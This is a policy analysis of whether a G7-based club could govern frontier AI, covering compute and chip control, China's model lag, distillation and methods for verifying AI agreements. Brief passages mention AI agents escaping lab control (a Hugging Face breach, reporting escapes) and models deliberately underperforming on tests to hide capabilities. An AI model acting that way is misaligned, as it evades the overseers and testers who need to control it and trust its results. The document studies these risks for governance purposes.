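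Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, believes governments should use such powers before they negotiate new ones. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. The EU and the United States could instead enforce European law and existing laws against hacking, and hold developers liable. He thinks the threat of prison for executives, or of fines in the billions, would soon end irresponsible behaviour.

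He is right that existing law is the fastest tool the six have, but it works less well on models that nobody is selling. A rule that applies when a model reaches the European market might not have stopped the internal test that led to the Hugging Face breach. A company can also release a model in Europe late, or not at all. European banks would then lack a tool for finding security flaws in their own software, while attackers elsewhere might have something similar.

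Both sides would lose from such a dispute, which gives the Europeans some bargaining power. At Évian, Macron said that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The threat would be stronger if Europe could buy elsewhere, but critics quoted in the same article put Europe years behind its American rivals.

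### Building a frontier model together

The most ambitious option is for the six to build their own alternative. After the June ban, Carney said Canada needed to "build out and diversify", and his government had already announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies, the Associated Press reported.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a project might work. The memo, published by Oxford's AI governance initiative, has 29 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio. It focuses on "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing power but too little money to stay at the frontier alone. These countries can buy foreign AI and become dependent on it, or avoid it and fall behind. The memo proposes a partnership with a few core research sites. Members would contribute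 money, chips, data or staff and get guaranteed access to the models in return.

The economic argument for pooling is sound. Running a model costs more as the number of users grows, but training it costs the same whether one country uses it or 20. If six countries each trained a similar model, they would pay for the same work six times.

The other six would still start far behind. Abecassis and colleagues counted computing power equal to 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in the United States in October 2025, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027, which would multiply the six's total several times over. But American companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while the EU had committed just over €20 billion.

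The memo projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the chips and equipment for a leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion. Rich countries could afford that together, but the estimates may be much too low. The memo puts a leading run in 2026 at about $1.15 billion, but includes a note that Amodei had expected $5 billion to $10 billion.

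Abecassis and colleagues answer that the partnership wouldn't have to match American spending. DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier for less money, and a public project could concentrate on making models reliable enough for hospitals and governments. They also hope to attract researchers home, since 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure is less encouraging than it looks because it includes people born elsewhere who now work for American companies.

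The plan doesn't end dependence on the United States either. According to notes in the memo, access to enough computing power means, in practice, access to American-made chips, and the gigafactory plan assumes members can keep buying them. A US president who could cut allies off from models could threaten to cut off chips as well. The partnership would be less exposed than a customer who rents a model, because chips already in a German data centre would keep working after an export ban. But it would run into trouble when it needed the next generation of chips.

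The project could also make frontier AI less safe, because another team near the frontier could put more pressure on the others to hurry and could have accidents of its own. The memo argues that a careful public project would attract researchers who dislike how companies work, and so push companies to be more careful. That might happen, but a partnership under pressure to justify tens of billions of euros could also start to behave like its competitors. The strongest reason for the project is insurance against being cut off, and making frontier AI safer is a weaker one.

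### Which absence matters more

For the six, America's absence matters more than China's. By the blueprint's figures, adding the United States would multiply the six's computing power by almost 15, while adding China would multiply it by about four. The six need American companies to provide models for testing, and they need American chips if they want to build their own models. The clearest recent case of developers losing control of their systems also happened at an American laboratory, and a club that included China but not the United States would have no authority over it.

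Washington may also be easier to win over than Beijing. It helped write the Hiroshima code, and it changed its mind about British testing within weeks. China would have to be convinced that a group founded by its rivals wasn't designed to contain it. An official in Paris or Ottawa with limited time could therefore do more good by persuading the Americans to share incident reports than by drafting terms for China to join.

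The United States is also only partly absent, because OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call without their government. The six can therefore start to develop tests and warning procedures with two of the most important companies. The companies may even welcome a common standard that saves them from dealing with a different one in each country. But the September order to withhold models from British testers shows that they might not keep their promises if Washington objected.

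If the United States joined, China would be the largest gap in the club's coverage. The members could set rules for most leading developers, but they would still need a way to deal with capable Chinese models that criminals anywhere could download. For now, the French proposal has failed because allies disagreed, and inviting China would not have changed the American position.

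## How much of frontier AI the club controls

A G7-based club could withhold access to compute, the machines and factories that make chips, or AI models, but only as far as its members control them. The G7's control differs across the three and depends heavily on the United States and on a few countries outside the group.

### Compute

The United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the UN panel's figures, which UN News (2026) also reported. The remaining 10% belongs to everyone else, including the rest of the G7. The Oxford blueprint's chip count shows a similar distribution. The club has about five times as much compute as China if the United States is a member, but only about a third as much as China if it isn't.

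The panel's shares cover only the largest machines, and they depend on what researchers can find out about those machines. If researchers assign each machine to the country where it is located, chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as Malaysian. The shares also don't show how the owners use their chips.

A small share can still be enough to train one very large model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 operations for training OpenAI's GPT-5. If all the Chinese chips in the Oxford count worked on a single job at 40% of their rated speed, they could perform that many operations in little more than a week. In practice, nobody could link them all together, and many are busy with other work. But China's shortage of chips doesn't rule out a frontier model. It mainly limits how many experiments Chinese researchers can run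 beforehand and how many people can use the finished model.

Cheap electricity won't make up for China's chip shortage. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips and memory to turn more of it into useful compute.

### Chipmaking

No country makes advanced AI chips alone, and several of the hardest steps happen outside the G7.

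| Step | Leading companies | Home country in the G7? |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia and other American companies | Yes |
| Building the lithography machines that print the finest patterns | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker | No |
| Supplying light-sensitive chemicals and the machines that apply them | Japanese companies, including Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Manufacturing the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | No |
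| Making the fast memory that sits beside the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Only the United States |

The Netherlands takes part in the G7 only through the European Union, and national governments rather than the EU issue export licences. ASML has never delivered any of its most advanced machines to China, because the Dutch government let the licence lapse in 2019 under American pressure. A club designed around chips would need the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea more than it needed Italy or Canada.

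Washington can influence these companies without a club. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over goods that foreign companies make with American technology, which every advanced chip factory uses. But a government that acts under pressure may enforce the rules less eagerly than one that helped write them. South Korea has a particular reason to hesitate, since Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in China.

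Chinese companies can make some AI chips with older machines, though with more difficulty. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Denying China chips gives it a strong reason to build its own supply, and the club's control over chips will weaken if China succeeds.

### Models

By Epoch AI's reckoning, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. The club's position here depends on how closely China follows. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index, which it has also used to compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), ran its own tests on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking, in AISI's *How Far Behind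 the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Measured by | Models compared | Abilities | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models, April 2026 | Five fields, from hacking to mathematics | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
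| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

The lag is how long ago the leading models reached the follower's current level. It doesn't predict how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier.

CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions, then estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that

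chance of success = σ(θ − δ)

CAISI rates AI models on a scale where an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. DeepSeek's model was about as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results put the same model level with American models that were only two months old. But the company chose which tests to report, whereas CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some it had never published, which developers can't easily train for. On one unpublished test, which involved rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On questions from a mathematics competition, they scored 97% and 100%.

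The choice of test also helps to explain reports that the gap has almost closed. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives a difference of 2.7%. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench tests. Models can score within a few percentage points of each other on one set of tests and far apart on another, and neither reported percentage can be converted into a lag in months.

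Converting points to months is difficult even within a single index. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to eight points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took about eight months to make that gain, but the frontier also includes other companies' models, which can reach a given level sooner.

AISI's estimates of the lag vary with the length of the task. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. The lag may be longer for attacks that require sustained planning, although AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

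Later tests suggest that China's summer models didn't close the gap in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reached that estimate for GLM-5.3. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes found Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, "significantly below" the latest frontier models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives its overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

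The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for general ability in July but had slipped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November, Tom's Hardware reported, the best American model scored 65 on the index used for that ranking and the best Chinese model scored 47, although a recent change of method accounts for part of the difference. A reasonable estimate of China's lag for most of 2026 is four to eight months, and the gap has probably grown since the summer. These comparisons leave out models that developers have not released.

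### Smuggled chips

Smugglers typically buy servers through a company in a third country, lie about who will use them, and ship them on to China. The American case over $2.5 billion of servers suggests the possible scale. At the price in MIRI's draft treaty, $2.5 billion would buy 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about a third as many as the Oxford blueprint counted in all of China. The true number may be much smaller, because the case rests on allegations and newer chips cost more.

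Governments and companies are making it harder to smuggle AI chips. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Nvidia has reportedly told its partners to stop supplying servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Chips that transmit their location could also help, if inspectors could trust the signal.

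### Rented data centres

As the United States tightened its export controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and data centres there rented processing power to Chinese customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that an October 2023 US rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but didn't expressly mention renting. The US Commerce Department now says that renting was illegal all along, which surprised many companies.

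The department's new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, removes the doubt. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. It also needs one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that report regularly. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the department presumes the supplier knew about the forbidden use if a data centre won't provide information about its customers. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

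The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which equals about 750 H100 chips. (The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes.) At 40% of their rated speed, 750 H100s could perform the 4 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek's R1 in about five months. They would need seven years to perform the number Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. The rule therefore allows enough chips to train a model like those of early 2025, but not a new frontier model.

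The rule has probably begun to work, although the evidence comes from unnamed insiders. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, says Z.ai's next flagship model could be delayed into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute, because it can't find enough inside China.

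Moonshot is now looking for chips to rent in Europe. The US rule also covers American chips there, but European governments are better placed to check who the customers are. Checking customers is one job the other six G7 members could do for a club, even though they own few chips.

### Distillation

A developer can distil a rival's model without seeing its weights. It still needs compute to train its own model, but it avoids much of the work of finding out what good answers look like.

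Anthropic said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI has also accused people associated with Moonshot of distillation. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency backed the general accusation in a joint statement on 8 September. But outsiders can't check how the companies traced the accounts, and both companies gain if governments act against their competitors.

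Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese developers train models on the answers of American ones, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026). One insider's account fits this conclusion, blaming the reported delay at Z.ai partly on better defences against distillation. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design, though both could have contributed. The evidence that Chinese labs use distillation is strong, but nobody outside them can say how much of their progress depends on it.

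American companies now block suspicious accounts and hide more of their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful to copy. According to GSMinfo, Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. One company's defences therefore do little if its competitors are careless. The club could ask all its developers to meet the same standard and to share details of the suspicious accounts they detect.

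### Open-weight releases

Open-weight releases help China because they spread capabilities to everyone. Members could forbid their own companies to publish weights, but Chinese developers would continue to publish theirs, and several of the strongest open-weight models are already Chinese.

AISI found that safeguards on these models did little to hinder its tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, so the testers asked again. The models are also cheap to run. One long run against the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

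When the threat is criminals outside China, the open-weight lag matters more than the gap between the two countries' best models. It is how long a club can keep a dangerous ability from people no government has approved, and how long defenders have to prepare. AISI puts the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

### What CoCom achieved

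Western governments have tried before to keep advanced technology from a rival. In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to restrict exports of militarily useful goods to the Soviet bloc, and they soon extended the controls to China. CoCom eventually included every NATO country of the time except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia, for a total of 17 members. It had no treaty. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods by consensus, and each government enforced them through its own export licences.

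CoCom's export controls helped keep the Soviet computer industry years behind the West. Engineers in the Soviet bloc copied the System/360, a family of computers that IBM announced in 1964, but their first copies didn't appear until the early 1970s. The controls made Western machines harder to buy and study, and copying kept Soviet engineers behind. Soviet planners were also bad at turning designs into reliable products, so the controls don't explain the whole delay. Chinese AI developers are months behind, a much shorter lag than the Soviet one.

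The allies often disagreed about how much trade to give up. After the Korean War began, they restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 because it wanted the business, and others followed. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology in a Soviet gas pipeline. The British, French, Italian and West German governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan backed down within months.

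One careless member could also undo the others' work. In the early 1980s, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines and their control systems. American officials said the equipment helped Soviet shipyards make quieter submarine propellers. CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has more members, but none of them can veto another's sales.

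With the November rule, as with the pipeline sanctions, Washington wants to control what foreign companies do with American technology. It has more leverage now because no one else can replace Nvidia's chips at scale or ASML's best machines. But Southeast Asian data centres have lost customers, and Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report of surplus capacity in the region. If third countries bear much of the cost, they will have little reason to look hard for violations. The controls would probably last longer if the club shared some of its benefits with the countries that lose business because of them.

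### Where the present danger comes from

So far, the members' dominance of frontier AI looks useful mainly because it lets them withhold things from non-members. It also makes them responsible for much of the risk. Rules that applied only to members would still cover the developers whose systems are newest and least understood.

The Hugging Face breach and the less severe incidents that Amodei acknowledged at Anthropic support this. A member government could require its developers to isolate their tests, monitor their agents and report escapes without Beijing's permission.

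The record of incidents may be lopsided, though, because American companies disclose more. A lab that keeps its safety test results private, as most leading Chinese labs did in 2025, might also keep an accident private. So the lack of known Chinese incidents is weak evidence that none happened. The American incidents are still good evidence that the club has plenty to do within its own member countries.

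### How long rules for members would be enough

If the most advanced models are always the most dangerous, the club covers the worst of the risk for as long as its members stay ahead. But if the danger comes from a particular ability, such as breaking into ordinary company networks, the club covers it only until outsiders build models that can do the same.

If Chinese models trail Anthropic's Mythos Preview (April 2026) by seven months, the average lag in Epoch AI's record, one would match it by about November. The shortest lag in that record would put the date in August, and the longest in June 2027. Kimi K3's July results suggest that August is too early for a match in hacking ability, and AISI warns that past lags don't show whether open-weight models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump. Even so, the time that club members' rules alone could contain such an ability is probably closer to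 one year than to five.

Rules that slow members down shorten the period in which they lead. If both sides' speeds stay constant,

months until China draws level = lead ÷ (China's speed − members' speed)

A speed of 1 is the normal pace of progress, and the lead is measured in months of progress at that pace. The speeds below are illustrative.

| Lead | Members' speed | China's speed | Months until China draws level |
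|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 16 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 32 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 1 | 80 |

In the third row, tighter chip controls and less distillation slow China as well. In the last row, members adopt precautions that slow them by only a tenth. Isolating tests and reporting escapes would probably slow them about as little, so the club could require both for years without losing its lead. But halving the pace of development would use up an eight-month lead in 16 months unless China slowed too.

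Compute still gives the members an advantage after China catches up in model capability. A developer with fewer chips can run fewer copies of a model, which matters if the danger comes from large numbers of agents working together. The advantage is smaller for open-weight models, because their users can rent chips anywhere, including in the United States. Members could require their own cloud companies to check for such use.

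American politics may be a tighter limit than any in these calculations. On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should get further ahead of China so that it could feel comfortable slowing down. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer.

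## What members can verify about an outsider

The size of the lead members want over China depends partly on how much they can find out about its AI work. If they could confirm that Chinese developers were also holding back, they could slow their own developers with less fear of losing the lead. Without that evidence, they would have to plan as if Chinese developers were moving as fast as they could.

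A member that accepts a rule can open its data centres to inspectors, hand over records and let its staff answer questions. The club then has to check that the member's declarations are true and complete. China has declared nothing to the club and owes it no access, so members have to rely on satellite images, trade records, intelligence and the models that Chinese companies release. Members can also withhold consent, as the United States did when it refused the French proposal.

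*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks: that a developer's declarations are accurate, that the declared work obeys the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A government can cheat by defeating only one of these. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres. A government that wanted to cheat would build a hidden data centre, so being good at catching false declarations would hardly help the inspectors.

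| What members want to know | Without China's consent | With China's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a large data centre exists | Often, from satellite images and trade records | Yes, because inspectors can visit and count the chips |
| Whether a large training run took place | Rarely, unless someone leaks it or the company releases the model | Partly, from records, sensors and reruns of some of the work |
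| Whether a model passed a safety test | Only if members can obtain the model and test it themselves | Probably, once both sides trust the computers that run the test |
| Whether a safeguard is in use | Only on services that members can try as customers | With difficulty, because inspectors have to know of every running copy |

Open-weight models are the easiest to check, as the British and American tests of Chinese models showed. But testers can examine only what a company releases. A dishonest company could also recognise testers of an online service by their questions or internet addresses and give them a safer version.

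### The available methods

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed many of the same methods as Baker and colleagues. They assumed the cheater was a government willing to spend billions of dollars, so a method that fails their standard might still work well on a company inside the club.

| Method | Does it need China's consent? | Does it work today? |
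|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | No | Yes, for large sites that nobody has disguised |
| Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | No | Yes, but the public can't judge how well |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Not for new chips that members and their partners make; yes for Chinese-made chips and those already in China | Partly; governments could start a registry within a year |
| Inspecting data centres | Yes | Yes |
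| Security features inside chips | Yes, in practice | Not against a determined government |
| Network taps and sensors beside chips | Yes | No; engineers still have to develop and test them |
| Interviewing staff | Yes, for staff in China | Yes, with uncertain reliability |
| Whistleblowers | Yes for a formal programme, no for someone who leaks or leaves | Yes, with uncertain reliability |

Most of these judgements about readiness date from 2024 and 2025, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) still described chip-monitoring methods as unfinished in July 2026.

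### A 200-megawatt training run

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, about seven and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but runs at 40% of that in practice. The developer allows 100 days for training, or 8.64 million seconds.

operations per chip = 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 = 3.456 × 10^21

chips needed = 5 × 10^26 ÷ (3.456 × 10^21) ≈ 145,000

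If each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs about 200 megawatts (MW), roughly as much as 180,000 American homes.

A site of that size is hard to miss, because nearly all its electricity becomes heat, which the operator has to remove. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that in satellite images, a data centre differs from other buildings mainly in its cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are rare on buildings so small. A program they cite, which searches satellite images for data centres, found every one above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that level. This is a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

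The images don't show what the chips are computing. The same 145,000 chips could be training a new model or answering questions for millions of customers. To conclude that a training run had taken place, members would need a leak, access to the site, or a finished model so capable that it implied one.

### Smaller, scattered and hidden runs

The developer could change the plan to make the work less visible.

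| Plan | Chips at each site | Power at each site |
|---|---|---|
| One site for 100 days | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| One site for 300 days | 48,000 | 68 MW |
| 30 sites for 100 days | 4,800 | 7 MW |
| One site for 100 days, after three years of better training methods | 5,400 | 7.5 MW |
| One site for 100 days, for a run of only 10^24 operations | 290 | 0.4 MW |

The last three plans fall below the 10 MW level. The fourth assumes that the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year. The fifth is a run at the upper limit that Scher and colleagues propose in MIRI's draft treaty, so satellites would do little to help enforce that limit. The cooling equipment of a data centre with around 1,000 H100 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container.

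Splitting a run across 30 sites used to be impractical because chips that train one model together have to exchange huge amounts of data. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 398* that Google DeepMind had found a way to cut the bandwidth needed to train across distant sites by a factor of about 100. The figures in the table ignore any slowdown from splitting, but Scher and Thiergart point out that a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford to pay 30% more for its training run. The greater deterrent may be that 30 sites need more builders, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk.

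A government could also disguise a large site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a government could run the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea, but only under demanding conditions, and that satellites would probably detect the construction. An ordinary industrial building would be a much easier disguise because deliveries and staff attract no attention there. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. The developer in the example would come within that range if it extended its run to 300 days.

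Running a finished model (inference) is even harder to detect. Separate groups of chips can each run their own copy while exchanging almost no data, and a small model can run on a laptop. Some training now resembles inference, because the model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Scattered chips can produce those attempts. A rule against large training runs would be a poor way to limit either activity, even if members could find every large data center.

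### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than buildings, because fewer than 20 factories make advanced chips. Governments could register each new chip as it left the factory, require owners to report every sale or move, and send inspectors to locate a random sample. The registry would work best if it had started years ago, because nobody has kept a central record of the millions of chips already sold, and smugglers have taken some to places where no registry could track them.

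Even so, Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those were as powerful as the chips in the example, they could carry out six such runs at once. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house just 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large buildings.

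Members can count the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia, but not those that Chinese factories make for Huawei. As export controls push China to make more of its own chips, the club's records will probably show less about Chinese computing power.

A chip could also help verify its location by exchanging signed messages with servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would show that the chip was nearby. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another machine answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that versions secure against a government were at least two years away. The United States could require this feature on exported chips without China's consent, but once the chips were in China, engineers there could try to take them apart.

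### Checking what the chips do

With China's consent, inspectors could account for computing time much as auditors account for money. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. The operator would declare how it used them, and inspectors would rerun random parts of the declared training on computers that both sides trust to see whether the results roughly match. Power sensors could show whether the chips did more work than the operator declared.

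If the inspectors can account for 97% of the chip-hours, the remaining 216,000 would still be enough for about 3 × 10^23 operations. That is less than a thousandth of what the example run needs, so the inspectors could rule out that run at that site. But 3 × 10^23 operations is about 30 times the threshold for requiring approval under MIRI's draft treaty.

Engineers could also build the checks into the chips, so each chip signs a record of the work it has done. These records would be the most detailed evidence available, but a rival government would have strong reasons to forge them. Baker and colleagues are wary of relying on current hardware. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop helped break an Intel security feature that had been certified as highly secure. Faults in a chip's design are usually permanent, so fixing one might mean replacing the chips. Replacing four million H100s at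 $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of this trouble because engineers can design them for security alone and add them to existing machines. A network tap would record a sample of the data passing between chips. But the most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that connects the chips.

Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler device that limits how fast data moves instead of reading it. Inspectors might let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside world. The chips could still run models for customers, but could not efficiently join a large training run elsewhere. Inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't have to see anyone's code.

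A secure chip can compute a short digital fingerprint of a model's weights during a test. Inspectors can compare it with the fingerprint of the model that the company later runs for customers, to check that this is the model that passed. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing of this general kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology. The trial is encouraging, but all three participants wanted it to succeed. A matching fingerprint also doesn't make up for a poor test, and a model may deliberately perform badly to hide what it can do.

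Safeguards are harder to check because one unmonitored copy of the weights can run without them. The most promising approach is to keep the weights in a few guarded data centres and monitor those closely, which is impossible for a model whose weights are already public.

### What people might reveal

Interviews and whistleblowers need no new technology, and large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Inspectors could question staff separately and look for contradictions. But a government could limit forbidden work to a small group of loyal people, and that group could shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

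A formal whistleblower programme would need Beijing's help, because employees would have to meet inspectors regularly and in private. Chinese engineers might doubt any promise by their government to protect them. Without Beijing's help, members could still offer asylum to whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also suggests searching financial records for chip rentals and suspicious hiring, and running sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a secret project.

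National intelligence agencies would probably do more than an international inspectorate to find secret sites. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies. Most G7 members would therefore depend on the United States here too. Spying could also make China less willing to accept inspectors, because Chinese officials would be harder to persuade that the inspectors only wanted to count chips.

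### Adding up weak evidence

None of these sources has to be reliable alone. Suppose satellite images have a 50% chance of exposing a secret training site, financial records 30%, and informants 40%. If the sources are independent, all three fail together only 21% of the time:

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.21

So the members have a 79% chance of finding the site.

But the sources may fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the government has hidden the site so well, with loyal staff and no unusual purchases, that none of the three can expose it. If each source's overall chance of success stays the same, their combined chance falls to about 65%. The club would gain more from a source with a different weakness than from another satellite that takes the same kind of picture.

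More sources also produce more false alarms. Suppose members watch 1,000 innocent buildings, and each source wrongly flags 5% of them. Together, the sources will flag about 143 buildings. If members act only when two sources agree, false alarms fall to about seven, but the chance of catching the real site drops to 35%, even if the sources are independent.

Inspections could resolve most of these doubts. If China agreed to short-notice inspections, members could follow up every weak signal and keep the 79%. Without that agreement, they can ask Beijing for an explanation, keep watching, or treat the suspicion as fact. China's consent to inspections would therefore make satellites and spies more useful too, even though neither requires it.

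### What rivals did in 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union developed ways to check each other while they were still enemies. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States delayed ratifying it for years, partly because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough from abroad.

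The Americans and Soviets also disagreed about how to measure nuclear tests. The Americans wanted to bury a cable near the bomb. The shock wave would crush the cable, and how fast it shortened would show how powerful the explosion was. The Soviets preferred to record the tremors from a distance, which required less access to their test site.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. Each side could check the other's methods against its own. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in June 1990, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force that December.

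The experiment shows that rivals can test instruments together before they trust each other, but not that they can do so at any time. Relations were already improving, and Reagan and Gorbachev had signed a treaty in December 1987 to eliminate a whole class of missiles. The scientists also knew which limit they were trying to verify. Washington and Beijing have no agreed limit on AI, and a training run, unlike an underground nuclear test, produces no seismic signal.

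### Building the tools with or without China

A club could start by developing the tools and using them on its own members, which have plenty of AI chips to practise on. Much of the equipment needs years of work, so a government that waits for an agreement may have nothing ready to install. Spending has been tiny. In 2024, funders granted $4.1 million, about the price of 137 H100s, for research on one leading family of monitoring devices.

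*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that if the US government ever takes over the development of the most advanced AI, it should set up a dedicated verification project and work with other countries on standards. A club could do this without waiting for a takeover. Trials between friendly countries would show how often verification devices raise false alarms, how much they slow the chips down and whether they leak secrets. A good early test would be whether American companies are willing to let French or Japanese inspectors use the devices.

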